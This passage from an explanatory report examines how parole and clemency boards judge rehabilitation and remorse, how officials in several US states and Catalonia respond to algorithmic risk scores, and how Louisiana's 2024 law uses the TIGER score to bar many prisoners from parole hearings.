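The California Supreme Court held in *In re Lawrence* (2008) that parole decisions must depend on whether the prisoner is dangerous now. To deny parole, a board or governor must have "some evidence" of present danger, and an old crime, however cruel, does not always provide it. In Lawrence's case, the evidence of rehabilitation was overwhelming, the crime was decades old, and its circumstances were unlikely to recur.

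A prisoner's understanding of his crime can change, and the California Supreme Court has left parole boards free to judge whether it has. In *In re Shaputis* (2008), the court upheld the refusal of parole to a man who had murdered his wife after years of violence against her and their children. Despite years of programmes, he had not gained "insight", which here means accepting responsibility for the crime and understanding what led to it. In a second ruling on his case, in 2011, the court warned judges against replacing the board's or governor's view of the evidence with their own. *The Strange Vicissitudes of Lifer Parole Victories and Defeats* (2012), by the appellate lawyer Fran Ternus, summarises that ruling as confirming that a prisoner's degree of insight is a proper consideration.

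Courts still intervene sometimes. When a governor did not believe Leslie Van Houten's explanation of her part in the 1969 Manson murders, the California Court of Appeal called his disbelief "unsupported intuition" that ignored decades of therapy and reflection. It also held that the fixed historical items in her risk assessment could not outweigh extensive evidence of rehabilitation.

California's parole grant rate for people serving life rose from 8 percent in 2008 to 30 percent in 2015. Young and colleagues attribute the increase partly to the 2008 rulings and better training for commissioners. Governors also let more of the board's grants stand, from 2.8 percent under Gray Davis to 28.8 percent under Schwarzenegger and about 86.5 percent under Jerry Brown in 2015. Greater reform among prisoners is unlikely to explain increases this large.

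### What clemency boards reward

Clemency boards look for much the same things. In *Mercy and the Construction of Social Control*, Horowitz studied commutation hearings in Iowa, Louisiana, Pennsylvania and Washington, observing some and analysing transcripts or recordings of about 250 others. Few applications succeeded. In 2016 Louisiana's board heard 178 cases and supported 29, and the governor granted six.

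All four boards favoured people who had obeyed every prison rule, taken as many courses as they could and helped to run them. In Louisiana, a woman with a hearing impairment explained that her disability and life sentence had kept her out of many programmes. A board member replied, "So, 6 programs in 23 years in prison?" and the board refused her unanimously. In Washington, a man had gone 29 years without breaking a rule, but the chair voted against him, mainly because he had declined to move to another prison to take a course called Thinking for a Change.

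Applicants also had to accept full responsibility and agree that they deserved their sentences. Shelby, who had helped her abusive partner in a murder and kidnapping, told Iowa's board that she was "just as guilty" as he was, and the board supported her. Jordan had taken part in a burglary in which someone else killed a man, and he complained to the same board that he was the only one still being punished for it. A member said he had come to the hearing leaning towards yes, but that Jordan blamed other people and had left the victim to bleed for hours without calling for help. Jordan had to wait ten years to apply again.

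In Pennsylvania, Reginald had served 39 years for shooting a man who had hit him. Two of the victim's sisters begged the board to release him, but two members voted no. Horowitz learned from people at the board that the reason was an old appeal in which Reginald had argued self-defence. The two members took this as a sign that he had not accepted responsibility.

At hearings, officials also told rejected applicants to take more courses, keep their records clean and apply again, even when victims' opposition or the nature of the crime made success unlikely. In one Louisiana case, Horowitz was in the room while board members privately discussed a man's application. They decided to refuse him because he had broken a prison rule just under a year earlier, and one of them voted yes only "to give him hope". On the record, they cited his high risk to society and the prosecutor's opposition. Afterwards,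 a member told Horowitz that the man was ready for release.

Horowitz concludes that boards use the hope of mercy to make prisoners obey and to persuade them that the system is just. Her examples are good evidence of what officials reward but weaker evidence of their motives, since a board that sincerely wanted people to reform would give prisoners much the same advice. She also could not tell whether the advice changed anyone.

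### What predicts a grant

Researchers have tested which facts about a case go with a grant of parole. Young and colleagues analysed a random sample of 754 California hearings for people serving life, held between October 2007 and January 2010. Bell (2019), in *A Stone of Hope*, analysed 426 hearings from 2014 and 2015 for people serving life for crimes they committed before the age of 18. The table shows how each factor affected the odds of parole when the others stayed the same. (The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no.)

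| Factor | All ages, 2007–10 | Under 18 at the crime, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologist's rating | More than 2 times higher if all ratings were low | One of the four strongest influences |
| Prosecutor opposes release | Lower | 33 times lower |
| Victim or relatives | No clear effect of attending | About 6 times lower if they oppose release |
| Private lawyer | Not tested | About 3 times higher |
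| First hearing | No clear effect | About 7 times lower |
| Black applicant | No clear effect | Nearly 3 times lower |
| Letter from a future employer | 3.5 times higher | Not in the final model |
| Expressing remorse or responsibility | No clear effect | Not tested |

In Bell's model, a prosecutor's opposition cut the chance of parole to about 3 percent for someone who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance. Some of that effect may come from facts about the case that prosecutors knew and the model left out.

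Commissioners often ask people who have been through Alcoholics Anonymous or a similar group about its Twelve Steps, for example "What is step 7?" In the earlier study, failing to answer cut the odds of parole to a fifth, while answering well did not help. Remorse made no clear difference, but commissioners may still consider it, judging it from a person's tone and manner, which a transcript does not show.

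Bell also built an index of rehabilitation from time since the last disciplinary report, courses taken and education. The board granted parole to 19 of the 20 people at the top level and refused 90 of the 92 at the bottom. At levels three to six, it granted 82 and refused 76. Commissioners may have seen real differences there that these three crude measures missed. But Bell's model implies that two men with the same good record could have very different chances. A white man with a private lawyer, in a medium-security prison, had an estimated 99 percent chance at his first hearing. A Black man with an appointed lawyer, in a maximum-security prison, who had served longer than usual and whose victim opposed his release, had an estimated 13 percent chance.

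Other evidence on lawyers is mixed. UnCommon Law, which represents people seeking parole, found that California applicants with private lawyers won parole at 36.3 percent of scheduled hearings between 2018 and early 2021, compared with 17.8 percent for those with state-appointed lawyers. San Quentin News' *Parole Board implements no changes despite millions in new funding* (2021) reports these figures, which aren't adjusted for differences between the two groups. People with private lawyers may have more family support, and private lawyers may choose promising clients. But appointed lawyers had much less time to prepare, because the state paid them a flat fee per hearing, at first no more than $400. *Representing juvenile lifers*, a study of written decisions in one state, found no link between having a lawyer and winning parole.

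*Racial Disparities in Lifer Parole Outcomes* (2021), which analysed more than 700 California hearings, found that Black applicants were less likely than white applicants to win parole, and that differences in their efforts at rehabilitation did not explain the gap. A significant part of it came from commissioners' reliance on psychologists' ratings, behaviour reports and prosecutors' recommendations. This may be why Young and colleagues, who held several of these assessments constant, found no effect of race.

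### The case for judging change

In 1984 a psychologist described Sandra Lawrence as "explosive" and said she avoided reality by keeping busy. By 1992 she could explain that she had killed Rubye Williams to get back at the man who had misled them both. The facts of her crime were the same, and only someone who talked to her could have found out how her understanding of it had changed. Conversation can also matter for someone like Owen, the hypothetical prisoner whose PATTERN score stayed high after six years of good conduct and courses. A board could ask him about the assault, check his answers against his record and decide that he had changed.

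The prospect of such a hearing may also give people a reason to change. Pennsylvania's board chair told Horowitz that hope keeps prisons safe and that older prisoners with hope set an example for younger ones. The best evidence for this is Kuziemko's finding that prisoners in Georgia behaved worse once they had lost their chance of parole. That supports parole in general more than judging remorse, because people can also work to improve a score that rewards courses and good conduct.

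There is also a moral argument for asking someone to account for what he did. It treats him as responsible for his actions and capable of acting differently. He can answer the board, correct its mistakes and disagree with it, but he can challenge a points-based score only by showing that someone added it up wrongly.

### The case against

In Bell's data, people who had appeared before the board at least once did much better than newcomers with similar records, and she suggests that they may have learned which words commissioners like to hear. People with learning difficulties do worse, perhaps because they struggle to follow and answer detailed questions. Commissioners also use stock phrases. Shammas's *The Perils of Parole Hearings* describes one refusing a man at his first hearing with the "ritualistic" formula that there was still a "nexus" to current dangerousness.

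Demanding remorse is hardest on people who did not commit the crime. Horowitz cites an estimate that up to 6 percent of prisoners may be innocent, and found that applicants who said they were innocent had almost no chance of release. Because applicants can show insight by admitting their crimes, an innocent person must either lie or appear to have learned nothing.

Board members also have reasons to refuse release that have nothing to do with the applicant. Someone they release may commit a terrible crime, as Reginald McFadden did soon after leaving prison in Pennsylvania, and everyone will know who voted for the release. If they refuse someone who would have lived peacefully, nobody will find out. Bell points out that a board could have a perfect record by never releasing anybody.

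William Smith's case shows how much these pressures can matter, because the political risk of refusing him changed even though his conduct stayed the same. He had driven the car in a Pennsylvania robbery in which someone else killed a man, and had served nearly 45 years. He was the prison's electrician, and staff trusted him enough to let him travel with its band. The board refused him by one vote in 2012 and again in 2016, after a stroke had put him in a wheelchair. A reporter then revealed that the state attorney general, Josh Shapiro, had cast the no vote, and several conservative politicians lost their seats. Shapiro asked for a new hearing and voted yes.

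Members' backgrounds may also influence their decisions. *California's youth offender law aimed to get more people out on parole*, a newspaper article reposted by UnCommon Law, reported that nine of California's 21 commissioners at the time were former prosecutors or prison guards. In Horowitz's four states, former prosecutors, judges and police chiefs were among those who most often voted no, but former wardens and guards seemed more open to mercy, perhaps because they had known people decades after their crimes.

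### Does judged change predict conduct after release?

A good test of a board's judgment would take two groups of the same age with similar records, one that the board had judged reformed and one that it had not, and follow both after release. Such comparisons are rare because boards usually keep the second group in prison.

None of the people in Bell's study who were released had returned to prison by July 2017, two to three years later. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that commissioners had identified the right people, because most had been in prison for about 20 years or more and were well past the age at which people commit most crimes. Because nobody returned, the data can't show whether the people who impressed the board most did better than those who only just persuaded it.

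The best evidence that boards notice something beyond age and record is still Kuziemko's study of the 1981 releases in Georgia. The evidence from New York is less favourable to the board. Laqueur and Copus found that the men it refused had about the same predicted risk as those it paroled. The refused men later had more violent felony arrests than the model predicted, so the board may have picked up a little about violence that the records did not contain. Neither study can separate a board's judgement about change from everything else it considers.

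In the federal data, people whose PATTERN scores fell reoffended less, although age accounted for part of the drop in scores. Horowitz cites research suggesting that serious violence, sexual misconduct or very frequent rule-breaking in prison may predict reoffending, but notes that much of the misconduct for which boards denied release does not. Being late once for a prison laundry job, for example, probably doesn't mean someone is more dangerous.

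Remorse and insight have the weakest support as signs of change. Bell and nine research assistants tried to rate insight from the transcripts but could not do so consistently, even after repeated discussions. They could recognise the rare person who had none, such as someone who said the victim deserved to die, but could not distinguish degrees of insight. Commissioners see and hear the person, so they may do better, but nobody has shown that they do. The nearest research concerns people convicted of sexual offences. A 2005 review of 82 studies by the Canadian researchers Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon found that denying the crime and lacking empathy for victims had little or no relationship with later sexual or violent offending. This may not hold for murder, but it is a reason to doubt that someone who apologises convincingly is safer to release.

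Bell thinks prediction is the wrong test, because a person can change as much as anyone could in prison and still commit a crime after returning to a bad situation. That would not prove the board wrong about him. She is right if people earn release by changing, as she argues California's law intends for those who committed their crimes as children. But California's general test is whether the person is dangerous now, and a board that refuses someone for lack of insight under that test is making a prediction. Even where change itself earns release, the board must be able to recognise it, and its decisions on people in the middle of Bell's index were split almost evenly.

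## Do officials still use their own judgement when shown a score?

Most parole boards that consult a risk score are free to ignore it, though in Louisiana a score can stop someone from applying at all. Whether scores push aside judgements about change and mercy therefore depends on how officials use the scores. Few researchers have studied this in parole hearings, and most of the evidence comes from American judges who see similar scores when they set bail or pass sentence. Like parole boards, these judges fear releasing someone who goes on to commit a terrible crime. But they usually know nothing about how the person has behaved over years in prison, so their decisions are only indirect evidence about parole.

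### How advice could displace judgement

Officials might defer to the score without forming a view of their own. They might form a view but give the score too much weight, so that a high number based on old convictions outweighs ten years of good conduct. Or they might disagree with the score and follow it anyway, because doing so protects them from blame. The decision matches the score in all of these cases. It also matches when an official thinks independently and reaches the same conclusion, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence either way.

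Fear of blame can also make officials more lenient when a score is low. Suppose a parole commissioner believes that a prisoner has a 10 percent chance of committing a serious crime if she releases him. She values his release at 10 points and counts the blame for such a crime as a loss of 80. The expected loss is 8 points, so she releases him. If his file contains a high risk score, reporters would ask after a crime why she ignored it, and the blame might be a loss of 150 points. The expected loss is now 15, so she refuses, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed. If the file contains a low score, the loss might be only 40, and she could release even a prisoner with a 20 percent chance of committing a serious crime.

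### Pennsylvania's forecasts

The fullest study of a parole board's response to a new score is Berk's (2016) *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, which evaluated the effects of a forecasting tool in Pennsylvania. In 2008, after men on parole shot dead two police officers, the governor ordered a review of the state's parole system. The National Institute of Justice then paid for the tool, which Richard Berk of the University of Pennsylvania helped to develop.

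The tool was a random forest, the method that Laqueur and Copus also used in New York. It predicted whether each prisoner would have a new arrest for violence, a new arrest for something else, or no new arrest. It also rated each forecast's reliability as low, medium or high, based on how consistently the algorithm reached the same answer for that person. The board already had scores from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised and its own guidelines, so the study shows what happened when the board received one more score, but it can't show how the board would have decided without any.

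From July to December 2012, the parole board had forecasts at some hearings but not others, because staff could not always get the data ready in time. This was almost as good as an experiment. Berk also had the forecasts that arrived too late, so he could compare people with the same forecast when the board had seen it and when it had not. Among 14,283 people having their first hearing after their minimum term, the board paroled 62 percent without forecasts and 58 percent with them. Berk thinks this gap is probably too small to matter.

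The next table gives the percentage of people with highly reliable forecasts who were paroled, split by whether they were serving a sentence for a violent crime.

| Forecast | Nonviolent crime, forecast not seen | Nonviolent crime, forecast seen | Violent crime, forecast not seen | Violent crime, forecast seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest for violence | 54 | 39 | 40 | 41 |
| Arrest for another crime | 51 | 52 | 47 | 45 |
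| No arrest | 70 | 73 | 58 | 60 |

The biggest change was for people in prison for a nonviolent crime who the tool predicted would be violent. Their parole rate was 15 percentage points lower when the board saw the forecast. The same forecast made no difference to the parole rate of people already serving time for violence, perhaps because the board thought them dangerous anyway. Favourable forecasts raised parole rates by only two or three points.

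That reading depends heavily on one number, a 15-point drop that Berk did not emphasise. He concluded that the overall pattern of releases had not changed. His tables allow 18 comparisons of this kind, so one or two large gaps could arise by chance. The results for medium-reliability forecasts are erratic. Among people serving time for violence, when the board did not see the forecasts, it paroled 61 percent of those forecast to be violent again and 56 percent of those forecast to stay out of trouble. When it did see the forecasts, it paroled 43 percent of those forecast to be violent again.

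People with forecasts were also more likely to be serving time for a violent crime (54 percent, compared with 34 percent of those without), though the two groups had similar ages, records and scores on the older risk tool. Staff had given violent cases priority because the board regarded them as the greatest threat. The board paroled 52 percent of people convicted of violence and 62 percent of others, so this imbalance alone could account for about two points of the four-point gap in parole rates.

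Comparing people within each column pair of the table removes that problem, but for people convicted of nonviolent crimes, the comparison is partly between earlier and later hearings, and something else may have changed in between. A longer report, Berk and Fink (2016), *An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions*, explains that board members interviewed only people convicted of violence, while hearing examiners interviewed the rest. Staff gave forecasts to the board members first, and to the examiners from March 2013.

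Berk also tried to estimate how many individual decisions would have changed. He trained a model on the decisions the board made with forecasts and applied it to 5,153 people whose hearings had no forecast. The model reversed 48 percent of the refusals and 17 percent of the grants, which suggests that the forecasts encouraged leniency. But a similar model classified only about 70 percent of the board's decisions correctly, so many of these reversals would have appeared even if the forecasts had changed nothing. Berk warns against taking the figures literally.

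Berk then compared rearrests among 10,381 people paroled before and after forecasts became routine, allowing for a gradual trend over time. Afterwards, the odds of an arrest for violence while on parole, compared with no arrest, were 0.66 times their earlier level, and the odds for other crimes were 0.81 times their earlier level. Applied to his base rates, these ratios mean a fall from 3.6 to about 2.5 percent for violence and from 29 to about 25 percent for other crimes.

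These are large improvements for a board that was releasing much the same mix of people as before, and Berk acknowledges that they may look too good to be true. He suggests that the training that came with the forecasts made members look more closely at every case, and that the board's decisions may have changed more after the first few months. A change in parole supervision at about the same time could also have produced the improvements. Berk knew of none, but he describes the practices of both the board and the prison department as "moving targets".

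Berk tested which facts best predicted the board's decisions, with and without the forecasts included. Behaviour in prison and the familiar risk indicators were the strongest predictors both times. This is the study's one reassuring result for people who worry about crowding out, because the new forecast did not displace the board's interest in how people had behaved.

### Do officials defer to the number?

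A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured deference more cleanly. A judge could release arrested people awaiting trial on a signed promise to return to court or require them to pay cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to rate the chance that someone will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout of the ratings and recommendation only in even-numbered cases. Staff calculated the ratings for every case, so the researchers also know how often the judge agreed with advice he or she had not seen.

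Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70 percent of cases without the printout and 75.5 percent with it. The advice therefore produced agreement in about one extra case in 18. This is how often the judge departed from it:

| | Judge not shown the advice | Judge shown the advice |
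|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was cash bail, judge required none | 57% (195 of 344) | 48% (162 of 335) |
| Recommendation was release without cash, judge required it | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |

In the trial, seeing the recommendation made the judge less likely to be lenient when it was harsh and less likely to be severe when it was mild. The two changes cancelled out, and the judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the advice. The advice therefore displaced a little leniency, but the judge still rejected harsh recommendations almost half the time after reading them.

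The advice did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the tool in every case would have made them worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble.

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other officials, found that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignored their sentencing tool. The tool, in place since July 2020, adds up points for facts such as age and past convictions. The judges called it "worthless" and "a waste of time", and even those who favoured risk scores in general criticised this one.

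The judges had little to defer to, because the state's sentencing commission, after years of public objections, had removed the score from what they see. For people with low or high scores, a box contains the words "Additional Information", which is meant to prompt the judge to order a background report. Some counties routinely order these reports and others seldom do. Judges had also received little useful explanation of the tool. Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and they probably knew more than most about risk scores. Since even they ignored the tool, other judges are unlikely to have relied on it.

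Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on how judges respond to such tools. They found that the tools have at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, that judges often override them, and that there is no sign judges rely on scores too much. They caution that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them in the United States. Prison staff may behave differently, because judges are used to making up their own minds and defending their independence.

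### Catalonia, where staff almost always agree

The strongest sign of deference comes from Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 and reassess every prisoner about every six months. A short version has ten items. Prisoners it rates high, and everyone convicted of violence, go on to a full version with 43 items and an interview. The full version gives a low, medium or high rating for the risk of reoffending, violence in prison, self-harm and failure to return from leave. Staff use the ratings in their reports on temporary leave, open prison conditions and parole, and can change any they think are wrong.

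Officials in Catalonia rarely overrule the score, according to Jordi Camps, the official in charge of rehabilitation there. He told Pascual (2021), for the El País article *RisCanvi*, that staff change the rating in only 1 percent of cases. He told AlgorithmWatch, for *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, that the final rating matches the computer's in 95 percent of cases "if not more". Both figures are his own estimates rather than published data. By either figure, Catalan staff override their tool far less often than the Dane County judge did.

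This could be deference, but the same staff fill in the form, so an interviewer who believes a man has changed can record that he is less impulsive or has better family support, and the rating will fall without any override. In Dane County the score came only from age and criminal records, so the judge could disagree only by departing from it. A rating also does not settle whether someone leaves prison. According to a psychologist in the prison service, staff may respond to a high rating by shortening leave or adding an electronic tag.

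Staff who agree with RisCanvi are not necessarily harsh, either. *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by the data company Dribia for the Catalan government, reports that the tool's cut-off points lean towards low and medium ratings to avoid wrongly labelling people as high risk. On the full version, 72 percent of people who went on to reoffend violently did not have a high rating for violence. Staff who always accepted the tool's ratings would rarely be too cautious, but they would miss most people who reoffend violently.

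One experiment suggests a milder kind of deference. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, asked participants to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison within two years. The participants included members of the public, data scientists, and professionals who used RisCanvi at work. After seeing an estimate from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, participants moved their predictions towards it and became more accurate on average. In discussions afterwards, the professionals said they would not accept a fully automated system but valued a second opinion on difficult cases. Nobody's liberty depended on these predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when they could be blamed for a mistake.

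The Spanish academic Martínez Cristóbal is more pessimistic. He argues that RisCanvi and a police tool for assessing domestic violence have led professionals to set aside their own judgement, partly because their institutions reward caution. His evidence is laws, technical evaluations and official documents, so he can show the pressures on staff but not how often they defer to the tools. The pressure is plausible because a definite rating is attractive to staff when the rules give them little else to rely on. According to *Las Juntas de Tratamiento en prisión* (2025), a study of the prison boards that decide on leave and open conditions in Catalonia, critics have often called the law too vague about how to assess a prisoner's behaviour and progress.

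### A high score and a good record

Glenn Rodríguez had been in New York's prisons since his teens for his part in a fatal robbery. By 2016 he had an excellent record of rehabilitation, but he also had a high COMPAS score, and the parole board refused him. He found that a member of staff had answered yes to a question on his assessment about whether he had notable disciplinary problems, although he had kept out of trouble for years. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who publicised his case, explained that because the formula was a trade secret, he could not show how much the disputed answer had raised his score, and he could not get anyone to correct the answer. He had to argue for parole despite his score, and the board released him in 2017.

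A single refusal can't show how much weight the commissioners gave to COMPAS, although the score appears here to have outweighed good evidence of change, because the crime itself could have been enough for them. New York's board also refused many people with low COMPAS scores, which suggests that it did not usually treat the score as decisive.

A board might still use scores selectively, citing high ones as a reason to refuse and ignoring low ones. That would harm people like Rodríguez without helping anyone else. Berk's figures for nonviolent offenders weakly fit this pattern, since unfavourable forecasts made more difference than favourable ones. But the board could also have been responding reasonably, because a warning of violence about someone with a nonviolent conviction may be the only thing in the file that it didn't already know.

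Courts can give prisoners some protection against a score that carries too much weight, as California's did for Leslie Van Houten. Prisoners have no such protection in most states, where courts check little more than whether the board held a hearing and gave reasons.

### A score as cover

The best evidence about blame comes from bail courts in Kentucky. Judges there had long been able to see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail for people at low or moderate risk. The calculation of risk stayed the same, so economists could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it.

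Before the law, 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 percent of them, according to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the law increased lenient decisions in these cases by about 50 percent. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so part of that increase may have come from judges who had not looked at it before. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30 to 40 percent increase to the recommendation itself, among defendants close to the boundary between moderate and high risk.

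In another test, Albright looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a tool that these defendants were low risk, so they learned nothing new about them from the recommendation, but it still raised lenient decisions by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame with its designers if something goes wrong. The judges may also have obeyed the law because they read it as a statement of what the legislature wanted.

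Virginia's judges seem to have used a risk score as a reason for leniency, which the people who introduced it did not intend. In the early 2000s, the state added the score to its sentencing guidelines for sexual offences, where it could only raise the recommended maximum. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that people just above a cut-off got sentences 34 percent longer than people just below it. But average sentences for sexual offences fell after the change, because judges became more lenient with those who scored low.

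Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected these judges politically. Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. The researchers call their explanation the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a Massachusetts prisoner whose crimes while on leave featured in attack advertisements during the 1988 presidential election. They can't prove it. The alternative is that the score convinced judges that sexual offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, but this is hard to believe because the tool ranked people against one another and did not show how often any of them reoffended.

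Removing lenient advice can lead officials to release fewer people. Albright cites research by David Hausman on U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which used a tool to advise officers whether to detain or release people. After the agency stopped the tool from recommending release, the release rate fell by half. The agency changed the risk calculation at the same time, so the lost recommendation may explain only part of the fall.

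Guidelines that would help a board defend a release do not always persuade it to be lenient. Alabama's parole guidelines combine a risk assessment with the seriousness of the crime, conduct in prison and participation in programmes. In the 2023 financial year the state's board paroled only about 8 percent of applicants, by its own figures, although the guidelines favoured release for most of them. Members could have cited the guidelines to defend almost any of these releases. Evidently, they either expected blame anyway or disagreed with the guidelines about who deserved release. The grant rate has risen since then but remains low, so members' own judgement still affects decisions much more than the guidelines do.

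### Which way overrides run, and for whom

Whether officials override a score to be more lenient or harsher depends largely on how its advice compares with what they already prefer. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while the judge required it in a quarter, so most of the judge's overrides were lenient. In cases with the printout, the judge was milder than the recommendation 17.1 percent of the time and harsher 7.4 percent of the time. Kentucky and Virginia introduced their recommendations partly to make judges more lenient, and overrides there were often harsher. In Virginia, judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders whom the guidelines recommended for an alternative to jail or prison. In Kentucky, even if judges chose not to require money bail 50 percent more often than before, they would still require it in about half of the cases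 where the law advised against it.

Parole boards in New York and Alabama have mostly behaved like the judges in Virginia and Kentucky. They still use their own judgement, which has often been harsher than the score, and they have refused release to many people whom a score or guideline favoured. More people would be released if these boards followed the advice more often.

Young defendants have gained the most from lenient overrides. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges often disregarded a high score when the defendant was young, apparently because they considered young people less to blame. Even so, the tool raised young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and the length of their sentences by 12 percent. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increases would have been 15 points and 53 percent. This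 is the clearest case in these studies of officials acting on a moral judgement despite a score. Their leniency is also one reason the tool did not measurably reduce reoffending.

Black defendants seem to have gained less. Earlier work by Albright, described by Pruss, found that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and that racial gaps in release grew. Virginia's tool had no clear effect on racial gaps across the state. But in the courts that responded most to the score, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants, partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. However, the Dane County trial found no substantial effect on racial differences, and a review of 21 articles that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi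 summarise found little evidence of one.

Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that seeing the tool's ratings made the judge in Dane County more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with men whom the tool rated as risky. Only about a fifth of the people in the trial were women, so this could easily be chance.

Some officials are also much better than others at knowing when to override a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 bail judges, a minority of whom made better decisions than the tool when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the tool were more likely to jail people with addresses in another state, which does little to predict whether someone will miss court or be arrested again.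 Parole boards have far more information than bail judges, but they get so little feedback that a commissioner could override scores badly for a whole career without noticing.

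## What happens when a score decides who may ask for parole?

Officials can override a risk score only if the case reaches them, and in Louisiana many cases no longer do. In August 2024 the state introduced an eligibility threshold that bars prisoners from parole hearings if a computer program rates them as a moderate or high risk. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have one of these ratings, although not all of them would otherwise be eligible for parole. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica, which investigated the rule with the New Orleans newsroom Verite News, that no other state uses scores to exclude so many people automatically.

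### A tool for assigning treatment

The program, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), came out of a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. The state corrections department developed it with researchers from Louisiana State University (LSU), using a $1.75 million federal grant. One of its creators, the lawyer Keith Nordyke, said the plan was to give extensive counselling, therapy and job training to the people most likely to reoffend. A high score was meant to get someone more help, as in Andrews and Bonta's theory of rehabilitation.

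The state began using the scores in parole decisions in 2018. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an article promoting the university's work, reports that the designers used 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people who had left Louisiana's prisons. It says TIGER is at least 80 percent accurate, compared with 62 percent for the 13-question tool it replaced. If accuracy means the share of correct predictions, the old tool was only slightly better than predicting that nobody would return to prison, which would have been right 58 percent of the time because about 42 percent of released people returned within five years. The old tool also rated most people medium risk, while TIGER rated most people low. The sociologist Ed Shihadeh, TIGER's other creator, blamed the old tool for keeping people in prison who posed little or no risk.

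Most of TIGER's inputs are static factors, such as past crimes, age at first arrest, work history, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. The score does not reflect anything people do in prison to rehabilitate themselves. Daniel, the hypothetical federal prisoner, lowered his PATTERN score by 17 points through six years of courses and work, but none of that would have changed his TIGER score. This omission mattered less when staff used the score to decide who needed courses.

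Two of the score's inputs raise fairness problems like those of COMPAS. Megan Stevenson, one of the researchers who studied Virginia's sentencing scores, told ProPublica that counting work history disadvantages poor people and that counting drug convictions disadvantages Black people. Nearly two thirds of Louisiana's prisoners are Black.

### What the 2024 law changed

A low rating already mattered in Louisiana law. Ordinarily all three members of a parole panel had to agree to release someone, but two votes were enough if the applicant met a list of conditions, one of which was a low rating. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) turned most of that list into requirements for everyone. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024), applicants now need:

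- a unanimous vote
- 36 months without a major disciplinary offence, instead of 12
- 100 hours of pre-release classes, if their prison offers them
- drug treatment, if they need it
- a literacy, school or job-skills qualification or course
- a low-risk rating

Courses therefore still matter, but only as extra conditions. A prisoner can complete all of them and still fail because of a drug conviction from 1994.

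The statute makes a low rating a condition for granting parole. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) explains that, in practice, the corrections department checks the rating before anyone schedules a hearing. The board could not parole people without a low rating anyway, but a hearing would at least let them point out that a score is wrong. The board's policy, *Parole Eligibility and Types of Parole* (2024), states that the board has no authority over who is eligible, so it cannot step in if a clerk enters the wrong age at first arrest. In New York, Glenn Rodríguez, whose COMPAS assessment contained a disputed answer, could still argue for release before the commissioners.

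A companion law ended parole for nearly all crimes committed on or after 1 August 2024, so the threshold mainly affects people who committed their crimes before then.

### Alexander, Allen and Givens

Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of about 70 who uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug crimes. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. His daughter had prepared a room for him in her New Orleans home. Two months before his scheduled September 2024 hearing, prison officials wrote to him that he was no longer eligible because TIGER had rated him a moderate risk.

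Parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and Alexander had once committed technical violations by drinking and staying out after curfew. The inputs ProPublica lists include age at first arrest but not current age, which may help explain how a man in his condition got a moderate rating. Officials told him he could do nothing to change the rating. His sentence had about five years left in spring 2025, and his family feared he would die before it ended. Keeping someone in a Louisiana prison costs about $37,000 a year and supervising a parolee about $2,200, so those five years would cost the state roughly $174,000 more than parole, not counting any extra medical care.

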